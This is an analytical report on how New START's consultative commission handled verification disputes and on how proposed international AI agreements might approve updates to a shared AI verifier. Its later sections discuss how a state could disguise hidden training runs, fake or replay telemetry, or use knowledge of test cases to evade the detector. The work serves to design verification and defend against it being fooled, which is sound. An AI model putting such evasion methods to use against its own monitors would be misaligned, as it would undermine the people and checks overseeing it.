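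The countermeasures preserved reciprocity, but they did not bring Russia back. In practice, they mainly left both governments with less information. In its last declaration, for September 1, 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Flatoff and Kimball (2024) report in *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* that the State Department thought Russia had "likely" stayed within the limit in 2023 but could not verify it.

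### Which problem stopped the commission

The disagreement over conversions was about what the treaty required. It probably made Russia less willing to help the United States maintain inspections, and it was one of the stated grounds for suspension. But it had existed since at least 2018, and the treaty had operated for years despite it, so it doesn't explain why the commission stopped when it did.

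Consultative commissions are well suited to removing practical obstacles such as the trouble with flights and visas. START's JCIC had agreed on flight routes, cargo limits and arrangements for diplomats to meet inspectors at airports. If getting inspectors to the United States had been Russia's main problem, it had good reason to go to Cairo and ask for guarantees. Russian officials cited the state of relations rather than a less political reason, such as a belief that the Americans would offer nothing useful there. The Russian government was more explicit in December 2023, when it rejected an American proposal for talks on nuclear risks and a successor to New START. It wrote that it saw no basis for dialogue while Washington disregarded its security concerns in Ukraine.

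This last decision was therefore political in that no change to an inspection procedure could have reversed it. Pranay Vaddi, the senior official for arms control at the US National Security Council, complained that Russia was linking arms control to other politics as nobody had done since the Cold War. His complaint had some merit, but the United States had also linked the two when it broke off the strategic stability dialogue because of the invasion. In September 2022 it also said that it would negotiate a successor to New START only after inspections resumed, a condition it dropped the following June. But those talks were optional, whereas the treaty required both sides to attend the BCC.

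### What the duty to meet was worth

The 45-day rule gave the United States a clear breach to cite. In the conversion dispute, each government could defend its own reading of the text, but a missed session was easier to judge because it only required counting days. That helped Washington explain to Congress and U.S. allies who had stopped cooperating, and strengthened the legal case for a response.

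However, the rule could not ensure a meeting, because the BCC could not act without both delegations. A complaint about Russia's absence would ordinarily have gone to the BCC, so Russia could block it by staying away. Even if Russia had attended, the rule would not have required it to agree to anything.

Some of the rules the parties had already agreed on could operate for a while without commission meetings. Russia supplied its regular data in September 2022, after it had closed its sites to inspectors and more than half a year after the invasion, and notifications continued until the suspension. But without meetings, the two sides couldn't easily fix those rules or deal with circumstances the drafters had not foreseen. They also lost their usual forum for deciding how much telemetry to exchange each year.

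While the commission failed to meet, New START's inspection rules stayed in force, which formally favored the side that wanted inspections. But there had been no inspections since March 2020, and Russia could keep it that way by doing nothing. A deadline for meeting puts little pressure on a party that prefers the status quo and is willing to be accused of non-compliance. The rule would have been stronger if a party that missed a session had automatically lost something it valued. The American countermeasures came closest to this, but they began only after Russia had given up most of the exchanges that the United States could withhold.

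The duty to meet had some use when relations were better. It gave officials a regular occasion to prepare positions and raise small problems, and the commission held 19 sessions. But both governments wanted to meet during most of those years, so the number of sessions is weak evidence that the obligation made them do so.

### After the treaty expired

New START allowed only one extension, so it could not continue beyond February 5, 2026 without a new agreement. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two countries negotiated. Donald Trump turned down the offer and did not try to negotiate a successor before the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The BCC's agreements ended with the treaty.

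The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote in *Садитесь, тройка!* that, for the first time since the 1970s, the two countries had no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, no informal understanding in its place and no talks on a new treaty. A few Cold War agreements meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings remained in force, including the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which the SCC had once overseen.

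The main obstacle to new talks was disagreement about who should take part. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control now had to include China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile". China refused to join in February 2026, saying that its forces were not on the same level as those of the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China has about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to Outlook India. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in October that Russia would accept either two-way or three-way talks, according to AiF's *Песков рассказал о позициях России, США и Китая по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

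On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. In the last, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date, format or agenda for the dialogue and agreed to no limits on weapons. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

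The next day, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He thought the declaration could still become a starting point (Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*). A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three countries had not scheduled separate consultations on nuclear risks, but their foreign ministries could agree on further steps (Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026)). In December, the Arms Control Association still found no negotiations under way in any format.

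There were two modest signs of movement. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would join arms control. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that Trump did not rule out mutual inspections as part of a future deal on reductions. However, China may not have dropped its demand, and inspections would need a new legal basis and new procedures.

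A narrower agreement may be easier to reach. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China notify one another before launching certain missiles. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia. China has resisted calls for new agreements, but it voluntarily gave the United States and others advance notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Such an agreement would reduce the risk of mistaking a test for an attack, but it would not let any of the three countries inspect another's weapons.

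## How proposed AI agreements would revise their verification methods

A consultative commission can revise a verification procedure only if every party agrees. Proposed AI agreements differ on whether to keep that rule. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns against building AI far more capable than humans, would let a majority of states change the methods. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, relies on the consent of both sides.

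Two other papers cover decisions in less detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking how states use large numbers of AI chips. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from earlier security agreements, including START and New START.

| Work | Who decides on a change | Vote | Time | Is the checking software covered? |
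|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Executive council of 15 states | Consensus if possible, otherwise a simple majority | Vote after 24 hours | Only in general terms, as a "method" |
| Harack and colleagues | The two sides together | Both must agree | No deadline in the part on hardware and code | Yes, both sides inspect it before it runs |
| Baker and colleagues | Outside the paper's scope | Outside the paper's scope | Outside the paper's scope | Yes, as something to secure and vet |
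| Wasil and colleagues | Left to future work | Left to future work | Left to future work | No, apart from a mention that AI may help with verification |

### A vote after 24 hours

The draft treaty would ban artificial superintelligence and, to support the ban, limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI model. A new international agency would track AI chips and check how they were used. The draft's introduction describes the text as illustrative and its numbers as best guesses, so the details matter less than the kind of procedure it proposes.

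The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two years. Each would have one vote and none a veto. A change to a technical definition or a verification method would go through these steps:

1. The agency's director-general proposes the change.
2. The Council tries to reach consensus, with the director-general's help.
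3. If it has not succeeded after 24 hours, it votes.
4. The change passes if a majority of the members present and voting accept it.

Ten members make a quorum. If only ten attended and all voted, six could change a verification method for the whole world, and those six need not include the United States, Russia or China.

A day is very little time to study new software. Under New START, Russia had 30 days to examine the new American neutron detectors, which were much simpler. The draft requires no testing period before a vote, so Council members might have to rely on the agency's own technical staff.

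In urgent cases, the director-general could act alone to change the training limits, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research for up to 30 days. This power does not cover verification methods. If inspectors discovered that a monitoring program was easy to fool, the director-general could lower the training limit the same day but would need the Council's approval to replace the program.

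The draft also has an unusually strict default rule. If the agency judges that its methods cannot show whether chips are doing prohibited work, the owner must switch the chips off, and the agency must keep confirming that they are off. Under New START, a disagreement over new equipment left the old procedure in place, which a reluctant host could easily tolerate. Under the draft treaty, the host would lose the use of its chips until the agency had an adequate method, so it would have good reason to accept one. But a hostile majority might use this rule to shut down a rival's data centers, and the draft does not specify which part of the agency would judge whether the methods were adequate.

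### What a majority could change

Changes to the purpose of an article or to the voting rules would need an amendment. Under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and the amendment fails if any party votes against it. If the Council recommends the amendment to all parties, it passes unless one of them rejects it within 90 days. The JCIC similarly treated an absent government's silence for 30 days as consent.

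The draft treaty's distinction between methods and purposes resembles New START's limit on technical changes, but the draft treaty gives the majority far more power. The BCC could not change New START's limit of 1,550 warheads. Under the draft treaty, a majority could change the training limit, initially 10²⁴ calculations for a full training run, and redefine the research that states had to ban. A government might therefore join under one limit and later be bound by a much lower one that it had voted against.

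The draft is less clear about tests of AI models, the closest it comes to describing the work of an AI verifier. The agency may require these tests and update its methods for them. The article on tests does not require a vote and is not listed among those subject to the Council's 24-hour procedure, although the Council might still intervene under its general power of oversight. The agency's own officials would run the tests. Governments "may be informed" which tests the officials ran and might get a summary of the results, but they would have no right under the draft to examine the software.

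### Two keys to the same machine

Harack and colleagues propose that before a state lets a rival's software examine its AI systems, both states inspect the hardware and the code. The state under examination would want proof that the software could not steal its secrets, and the other state would want proof that nobody had altered the software to hide a violation.

Two existing techniques could together let both governments review a program and later confirm that the same program was running. In remote attestation, a computer uses a secret key built into its hardware to prove which code it is running. Confidential computing also prevents the machine's operator from seeing the code or data inside. The reviewed program could include AI, such as a specialized system that reads documents or analyzes video.

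The most sensitive checks would take place in a data center under neutral control, preferably in a neutral country. Both governments would monitor it, and normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. This rule would presumably cover software updates, giving each government a veto over them. Either government might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the facility's memory without the other's consent, so one that felt cheated could stop the whole system.

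Replacing hardware would be harder than replacing code. Inspectors would return whenever the monitored state wanted to reconfigure its equipment or replace a broken part. But nobody knows how to inspect an advanced chip fully without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. Russia could examine one American detector and expect the others to match, but examining one chip would give much less assurance about the rest. The report therefore considers using simpler chips for verification. Inspectors could examine these, but they would probably be slower.

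Mutual inspection could also miss some changes to the verification method. Under the report's proposal, both sides could examine the verification equipment, but at least some of the test material would stay secret, presumably so that nobody could prepare a model for the test. A government that replaced its secret questions could change what the system detected without changing any code the other side had reviewed. The other government could run its own checks on the hidden material but could not read it directly.

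Rival states could find flaws in the verification software before they caused a dispute by developing it together, or by publishing it and paying outsiders who discovered weaknesses. Harack and colleagues suggest that the rewards might rise with each consolidated version of the published standard. Each new version would then get some outside testing, but the two governments would still have to agree to install it.

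### Majority voting and the two-party veto

In a commission with two members, a majority is both of them, so the United States and China could adopt majority voting only by giving votes to other states or to independent officials.

States negotiating an AI agreement would have some reason to consider alternatives to consensus. Wasil and colleagues describe how consensus slowed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that agrees on lists of weapons and technologies for export control. Russia has impeded updates to the lists, and other members have adopted controls outside the arrangement. Acting separately would be much less useful for a shared AI verifier. If only some states installed an update, a disagreement about results could come from the difference in software.

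In the same paper, Wasil and colleagues suggest that a bilateral AI agreement could borrow from START, because two-party agreements can avoid gridlock, although they may break down when relations worsen. Russia's suspension of New START supports the warning. The point about gridlock is less convincing, since the United States and Russia argued for years about converted bombers and launch tubes with no other party involved. Some disputes under START ended in practical compromises that left the legal question open, although Wasil and colleagues write that the parties successfully resolved their disputes through the JCIC and diplomatic channels.

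A body that votes by majority can adopt a rule faster than one that needs consensus, but it may not be able to make a powerful state obey. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 41-state executive council takes most decisions by a two-thirds vote. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but according to Wasil and colleagues the case remained largely unresolved, partly because Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council.

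The draft treaty on superintelligence would enforce majority decisions with much harsher measures. An outvoted state could withdraw, but only after 12 months' notice, and it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Other states could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These threats might keep a small country in the treaty, but they would also make a nuclear power less willing to join, because other states could outvote it on the software inside its own data centers.

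A veto therefore seems the more realistic rule for two rivals, despite the delays. It would also make the results harder to dispute, because a government that had examined and approved an update could not easily claim that the other side had imposed it. But a veto would let either government keep a faulty version in use, so the two would need to decide in advance what would apply while they disagreed.

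### Reducing the number of decisions

Part of the problem comes from writing too much detail into a treaty. The draft treaty applies to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. As chips improve, smaller and cheaper machines will exceed that limit, and the Council will have to decide whether to raise it.

Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They don't tie this definition to today's leading chips, because today's industrial equipment may later become consumer hardware. The BCC solved a similar problem in 2017 when it replaced the description of one American detector with a general entry. Their general wording would make some revisions unnecessary, although governments could still argue about which chips were "high-end".

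The paper also treats monitoring and testing as separate tasks. Inspectors must establish which models, data and code a state has used, whatever rule they are checking, and can then run the relevant tests on them. States could therefore replace a test without rebuilding the equipment that gathers the evidence. If governments approved the two parts separately, a dispute over a new test would not have to delay repairs to the monitoring equipment.

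The six verification layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues intend each layer, once fully developed, to be able to verify compliance without the others. If two governments could not agree on new software for the sensors, they could rely on the remaining layers for a while.

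For now, verification would rely mostly on people. The paper warns that states could probably circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

The paper focuses on verification protocols rather than which organizations should carry them out, so it does not specify who could approve a new version. It does call for "mutually vetted" devices, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action the verification equipment can take, such as blocking the use of a chip.

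### An AI system that both sides trust

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a "mutually trusted AI system" might evaluate another country's models without revealing sensitive information. They think this would be very useful but would depend on favorable developments in AI. They also point to secure hardware that would run only code both countries had approved. Their summary does not address who would approve a replacement for the trusted system, or whether the old version would stay in use until then.

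Neither the draft treaty nor Wasil and colleagues propose a consultative commission for an AI verifier that two states hold jointly. It is unclear whether anyone has proposed one elsewhere.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government described them as verification bodies. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.

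InfoCom (2026) pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* that the announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo also expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff.

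Such a channel could let officials practice discussing AI failures, but each side would be reporting on itself. Verification would require much more openness, and Trump ruled out sharing American AI technology. He said the United States was leading China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported the White House's statement that the next exchange in the dialogue would take place by November. These accounts all predate that exchange, so they cannot show whether it took place or what it produced. The dialogue that Trump and Xi promised with Putin in Shenzhen that month concerned nuclear risks.

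## A worked case: approving an update to a shared AI verifier

This case is hypothetical. Two rival states, A and B, have agreed to declare every AI training run above a certain size. They share a model that reads records from both countries' data centers, such as power use and network traffic, and flags anything that looks like an undeclared run. When it flags something, the state concerned must explain the activity and, if the explanation is inadequate, admit inspectors. A consultative commission supervises the system and has the same powers as the New START commission.

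Both states then begin installing a new kind of chip. Version 1 of the model was trained on records of older chips, and engineers in A find that it misses some training runs on the new ones. They retrain it and propose version 2.

The fault is realistic. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip from outside. They could tell training apart from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models left out of the detector's training data. But every recording came from that one chip. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power signature on other hardware as an open research problem, so A and B would probably need new recordings for each new kind of chip.

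### Notice and classification

A first sends B a notification that identifies version 2, gives the reason for it and lists the changes to the code, the training data, the alarm threshold and the chips covered. The Bilateral Consultative Commission set the precedent by requiring notice of the manufacturer and model before inspectors could bring in new equipment for checking seals.

A notice about seals gave the host little to exploit, but B would learn from this one that hidden runs on the new chips may go unnoticed until the two states install version 2. A could describe the fault vaguely, but then B could not judge whether the update was necessary. It would be safer for the two states to agree in advance that such a notice triggers a temporary measure, such as visits to the halls with new chips.

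The two states next decide how much approval the update needs. New START had three procedures for replacing an instrument, depending on how far the new item differed from the listed one. A and B could classify software by its effect on alarms:

| Effect of the update | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Same alarms on past records | Fixing a crash | Technical staff of both states |
| Different alarms, same activities covered | Recognizing training on new chips | Signed commission agreement |
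| New activities covered, or many more alarms for lawful work | Flagging large-scale inference | Amendment |

To find the right row, staff run both versions on an archive of past records that the two states have already labeled, and examine every case where the results differ. B has 14 days to accept A's classification or object, the same amount of time START gave a party to answer a request for a session. If the only problem is how to interpret an existing rule, the commissioners can settle it with matching statements, as the Bilateral Consultative Commission did in 2013 for the signs beside missile hatches.

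The archive holds few records from the new chips, where version 2 matters most. A and B can therefore classify the update only provisionally as a technical change for the commission to approve, and they must review that classification after testing.

### How the same task can create new obligations

The written task of both versions is to flag undeclared training runs above the agreed size, but Version 2 could still change what each state has to tolerate.

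Suppose B runs 20,000 lawful jobs a month that it does not have to declare. Version 1 wrongly flags 0.05 percent of them and version 2 flags 0.25 percent. If one alarm in five ends in a visit, the effect on B is as follows:

- version 1: 20,000 × 0.0005 = 10 false alarms and 2 visits a month
- version 2: 20,000 × 0.0025 = 50 false alarms and 10 visits a month

New START fixed the number of inspections at 18 a year for each side. In this example, the number rises from 24 to 120 a year with no change to the treaty's text. B could reasonably say that its right to be left alone when it complies had shrunk, and that A had used a software update to get what it would otherwise have had to negotiate.

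The update might also change which activities count as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance. Developers can now improve results by using more computation when a model answers, and ways of adapting finished models are becoming more powerful. Some models also use only part of their network for each input, which makes it unclear how much computation to count. Engineers who retrain the verifier have to label such cases one way or the other, so they may settle a disputed treaty definition without noticing.

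The commission therefore needs a rule it can apply before anyone argues about the word "substantive". A and B could write into their agreement a limit on false alarms and a list of activities that do not require declaration. An update that exceeded the limit or flagged a listed activity would go to the two governments as an amendment. Such a rule would miss some cases, since nobody can list every future kind of computing, but both delegations could use test results to check whether it applied to an update.

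Updating the model can't solve every problem. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a technical rule doesn't establish that the rule serves its purpose. Harack and colleagues plan on the assumption that better algorithms may drastically increase what developers can do with a given amount of computing. If that happened, version 2 might catch every run above the agreed size while smaller runs became just as worrying. Governments would have to decide whether to lower the size limit.

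### Demonstration and joint testing

A now shows version 2 to B's specialists. New START's procedure for demonstrating telemetry equipment is a good model for this demonstration. A would apply both versions to the same records from new chips, so that B could see which runs version 1 misses.

The two states also need to know that the model demonstrated is the one they will later install. Scher and Thiergart note that confirming that evaluators have the correct model may be difficult even in a trusted data center. Before B's team goes home, each side therefore calculates a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file even slightly.

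A chose the records for its own demonstration, so B will want tests that A did not choose. The 2007 arrangement for SS-25 missiles offers a precedent, since it let the United States try a procedure on a deployed missile before committing itself. A and B could test version 2 in the kind of mutually verified data center that Harack and colleagues propose, although none exists yet. Scher and Thiergart think the problem of running agreed evaluation code on secure hardware is nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but they doubt that current hardware is secure enough for rival states.

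Suppose staff from both states carry out 300 independent hidden training runs and version 2 catches them all. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect result in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The tests thus put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the miss rate. When there are no misses, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so reducing it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. One miss in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent, and the testers would then need 473 cases in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1 percent.

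The tests must be independent, and that is harder to arrange than a large number of recordings. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), researchers collected more than 1,400 labeled records, over 100 hours of data in all. The records cover 93 distinct training workloads, of which 59 were disguised as something else. Several records of one workload are likely to succeed or fail together, so the number of workloads is the safer one to use:

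| Distinct cases, no misses | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 93 | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows show what a perfect score on fresh test sets of those sizes would establish, not the results of that experiment. Even the third row would require a much more varied collection of training runs than the researchers had. The commission would also need lawful jobs in the test set, because a model that flagged every job would never miss a hidden run.

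### What the tests do not sample

A miss rate of 1 percent applies only to runs like those in the tests. A state that wanted to cheat would look for a method the testers had not thought of, and if it found one, it could use it every time. The verifier might then miss close to 100 percent of that state's runs, even though the results of the 300 successful tests would still be accurate for the cases they covered.

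The H200 experiment gives some idea of the problem. The researchers tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For each one, they trained a detector to resist the others, then tested it on the one left out. The detector caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four tests, which is encouraging because it had seen no examples of the disguise being tested. But a cheating state needs only one method that works, and the researchers do not claim the same result for the fourth.

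Here the comparison with inspection equipment starts to fail. A neutron detector responds to neutrons whatever the host intends, and inspectors can check it with a radioactive source. A and B have no equivalent way to check a model and can only run more test cases. The three-centimeter tolerance for Trident II covers also has no good counterpart. Distance is a single quantity, so a small error in it has limited significance, but two versions of a model might agree on 99.9 percent of records and differ on the one kind of disguise that B had learned to use.

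Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about AI model evaluations in general, which may omit whole categories of risk or cover a category too thinly. A and B could reduce the problem by paying teams to invent disguises and adding the successful ones to the test set. That would widen the sample, but they still wouldn't know how many methods of disguise remained undiscovered.

### Who may see the test cases

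Giving B all the test cases would help win its confidence, but it would also show B which disguises version 2 detects. Because each state is both inspector and inspected, B could then avoid those disguises and concentrate on others. If the results included the disguises that version 2 missed, B would not have to search for one that works.

B could learn almost as much from cases it wrote itself. If it submitted 150 hidden runs, each with a different disguise, and got the result for each one, it would learn which disguises work. The two states should therefore release only totals and allow one round of testing for each version, because with repeated rounds B could change one case at a time and see how the total changed.

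Secrecy also creates the opposite risk, that B could label lawful jobs as hidden training to make version 2 look bad. To discourage this, each state could deposit a hash of its secret cases before the test, which would prevent it from replacing them afterward. If the two states disagreed about the result, joint staff could open a random sample and check the labels. The state that supplied the cases would lose the secrecy of that sample, so it would have a reason to avoid frivolous disputes.

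Access to the model matters at least as much. New START let the host buy or examine one of each new type of radiation detector. If B could take home a copy of version 2, it could try millions of disguises in private, and keeping A's test cases secret would achieve little. B's experts should instead examine the code and the model inside the joint facility. They would have less time and poorer tools there, and might reasonably refuse to approve something they could not study properly. I see no arrangement in the arms control precedents that would give both states full inspection while keeping the model's weaknesses hidden.

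The training data cause a similar problem. Many of A's examples come from its own data centers and may reveal how its chips perform. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) raises this concern about joint work on verification technology in general, since each side may have to disclose sensitive information about its existing technology. The paper also notes that formal methods, which use mathematics to check how a system can behave, may uncover properties the system's developers did not know about. If A's and B's experts found a weakness that way, both governments would learn of it at once.

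### Reply, signature and seals

Once testing ends, B has 30 days to accept version 2 or refuse it with an explanation, as a host did for tamper detection equipment under New START. B should have to identify a failed test, a right that the update would affect, or information that the model might expose, so that A can correct the problem and submit a new version.

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission treated silence as consent but let signatories exempt a text from that rule. A and B could treat silence as consent to a bug fix that leaves every alarm unchanged, but they should require an answer for a retrained model, because silence may only mean that B's analysts have not finished.

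If B accepts, the two commissioners sign a numbered agreement that replaces the entry for version 1, much as Agreement 6 replaced one sentence of New START's Protocol. The new entry gives the hash of version 2, its alarm threshold and the chips on which the two states tested it. The entry is much more specific than the general description of American neutron detectors that the commission adopted in 2017. A general entry such as "a model that detects training" would allow the use of version 3 without testing.

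Each state then seals the approved version, following the precedent of the rule that let both sides put their own seals on the detectors' carrying cases. The seals here are digital signatures on the hash, and the computers that run the verifier start only if the file matches both signatures. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, has proposed hashing inspected code to protect it from later changes and to give inspectors a lasting record of what it should be. CSET had systems such as military drones in mind, but the method would work for any file that stays the same. Because it would not work for a model that kept learning from new records, A and B have to freeze version 2 and approve each later change separately.

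Sealing the model does not protect the records it reads. The H200 researchers chose to measure power from outside because an operator can fake or replay the readings that the chip's own software supplies. The two states would also have to put physical seals on the sensors and their cables and inspect them.

### Returning to the old version

Version 2 may fail in use even after good tests. The agreement should therefore require a sealed copy of version 1 at each site and state when the two sides will go back to it. This arrangement has two partial precedents. Under New START, a detector that proved able to measure other kinds of radiation had to leave the country. The JCIC's first agreement applied provisionally until July 31, 1993, unless START took effect earlier. During that period, any party could end provisional application by notifying the others, and the parties could agree to extend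 it.

A and B might use a 90-day provisional period, during which either could restore version 1 if a seal was broken or false alarms exceeded the ceiling. After that, both would have to agree to restore it.

Reverting to an old version is less safe for software than it was for detectors. An old neutron detector would have worked as well as before, but version 1 would still miss runs on the new chips, and B would know it. If the parties return to version 1, they should also resume visits to the new halls.

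### What applies if B refuses

The treaty must also specify what happens if B never approves version 2. In this example, A values the new version at 10, the old one at 6 and having no verifier at 0. B values them at 4, 5 and 0. B might prefer version 1 because it produces fewer false alarms or because B hopes to hide something, and A cannot tell which from these values. The units are arbitrary, but the order of the values determines what B does.

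If version 1 stays in use until both approve a replacement, B refuses the update because it gets 5 by refusing and 4 by accepting. A gets 6. New START treated disputed equipment this way, and START's rule for missiles with new front sections similarly let the owner wait. If the verifier lapses without an agreement, B would get 0 by refusing, so it accepts and gets 4, while A gets 10.

The threat of a lapse therefore leads B to approve the better verifier, as long as B considers only the verifier. If B refuses because of a war, sanctions or another outside dispute, both get nothing. Let *q* be the chance of such a refusal. A's expected value under the lapse rule is 10 × (1 − *q*), compared with a certain 6 if the old version stays. A should prefer the lapse rule only if *q* is below 40 percent.

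B should never prefer the lapse rule, since B gets 5 if the old version stays and at most 4 otherwise. B might still accept the rule when negotiating the treaty if it expected to propose about half the updates. Averaging A's and B's values gives 5.5 for keeping the old version and 7 × (1 − *q*) for the lapse rule, so the lapse rule is better only if *q* is below about 21 percent. After Russia's refusal to attend the Cairo session in 2022, few governments would assume that outside quarrels were that unlikely over the life of a treaty.

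Another weakness of the lapse rule is that A could add features B disliked, and B would still have to sign as long as the whole update was worth more than 0 to it. The draft treaty to ban superintelligence would put even more pressure on the host, because it requires switching off chips that inspectors cannot check.

A third default would keep version 1 and add visits to the halls with new chips. Suppose A values this combination at 8 and B at 3:

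| What applies without agreement | If B considers only the verifier | If B refuses for outside reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 stays | B refuses: A 6, B 5 | A 6, B 5 |
| The verifier lapses | B accepts: A 10, B 4 | A 0, B 0 |
| Version 1 stays, with visits | B accepts: A 10, B 4 | A 8, B 3 |

This looks like the best rule of the three. B has a reason to approve version 2, which it values at 4, because it values the default at only 3, and the verifier keeps running during an outside quarrel. But these figures assume that B admits the visitors. If B could turn them away without consequences, it would have version 1 alone, which it values at 5, and would refuse the update. The default works only if refusing a visit has consequences that B wants to avoid. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define such a refusal as a procedural violation, or that other states could presume it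 indicated a substantive one. Experience with New START suggests that remedying a clear breach is harder than establishing it.

### Two sessions a year

Even with full cooperation, A and B need 15 weeks to complete the procedure, allowing two for classification, two to prepare the demonstration, six for testing, four for B's reply and one for signing and sealing. If the commission meets only twice a year and signs agreements only at its sessions, a fault discovered just after a session may have to wait 26 weeks.

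In 2026, the research organization Epoch AI used an index combining more than 50 benchmarks to measure how long each leading AI model had stayed ahead of the others. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. A 26-week gap between sessions is almost four times as long as that, and even the 15-week procedure is about twice as long. GPT-4 had earlier led for 352 days, so twice-yearly sessions would have looked much less slow in 2023.

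This comparison probably exaggerates how often the verifier needs an update. Epoch AI counted any increase in a model's estimated score as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. A new leader may also run on the same chips as the last one and leave similar records. Epoch AI's figure does not measure new hardware or training methods, which matter more to the verifier. But a more capable model might help B find ways around version 1, even if B's data centers had not changed.

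Arms control commissions could work slowly because their equipment lasted. Inspectors had used the same design of American neutron detector for almost 30 years, so waiting a few months for its replacement did little harm. If A and B need a new version of the verifier every year, a 15-week approval means they use one with a known fault for more than a quarter of the time.

### Ways to shorten the delay

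A standing technical group would save the most time. Engineers from both states could work at the joint facility all year, maintain the archive, classify updates and start tests without waiting for the commissioners. Experts on site settled the dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk in five days. The commissioners would still sign, but they could do so between sessions once they had the test results. The group would need protection from its own governments, which might use it to collect intelligence or instruct its members to stall. It couldn't help if B had already decided to refuse.

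A and B would have fewer decisions to make if they approved some classes of update in advance. They could agree that staff may correct software errors, or add a new chip after a specified number of successful tests, as long as the alarms for older chips stay the same. New START's rules on equipment for checking seals were a partial precedent, though the host still had to approve each model.

Many small changes may add up to a large one. If each of ten updates raises the number of false alarms by 2 percent, which nobody would consider substantive, the total rises by about 22 percent. Staff should compare every update with the last version that the commissioners signed, and send it to the commission when the accumulated difference passes an agreed limit. Retraining the whole model should not qualify for a pre-approved class, because it can change results on records unrelated to the fault.

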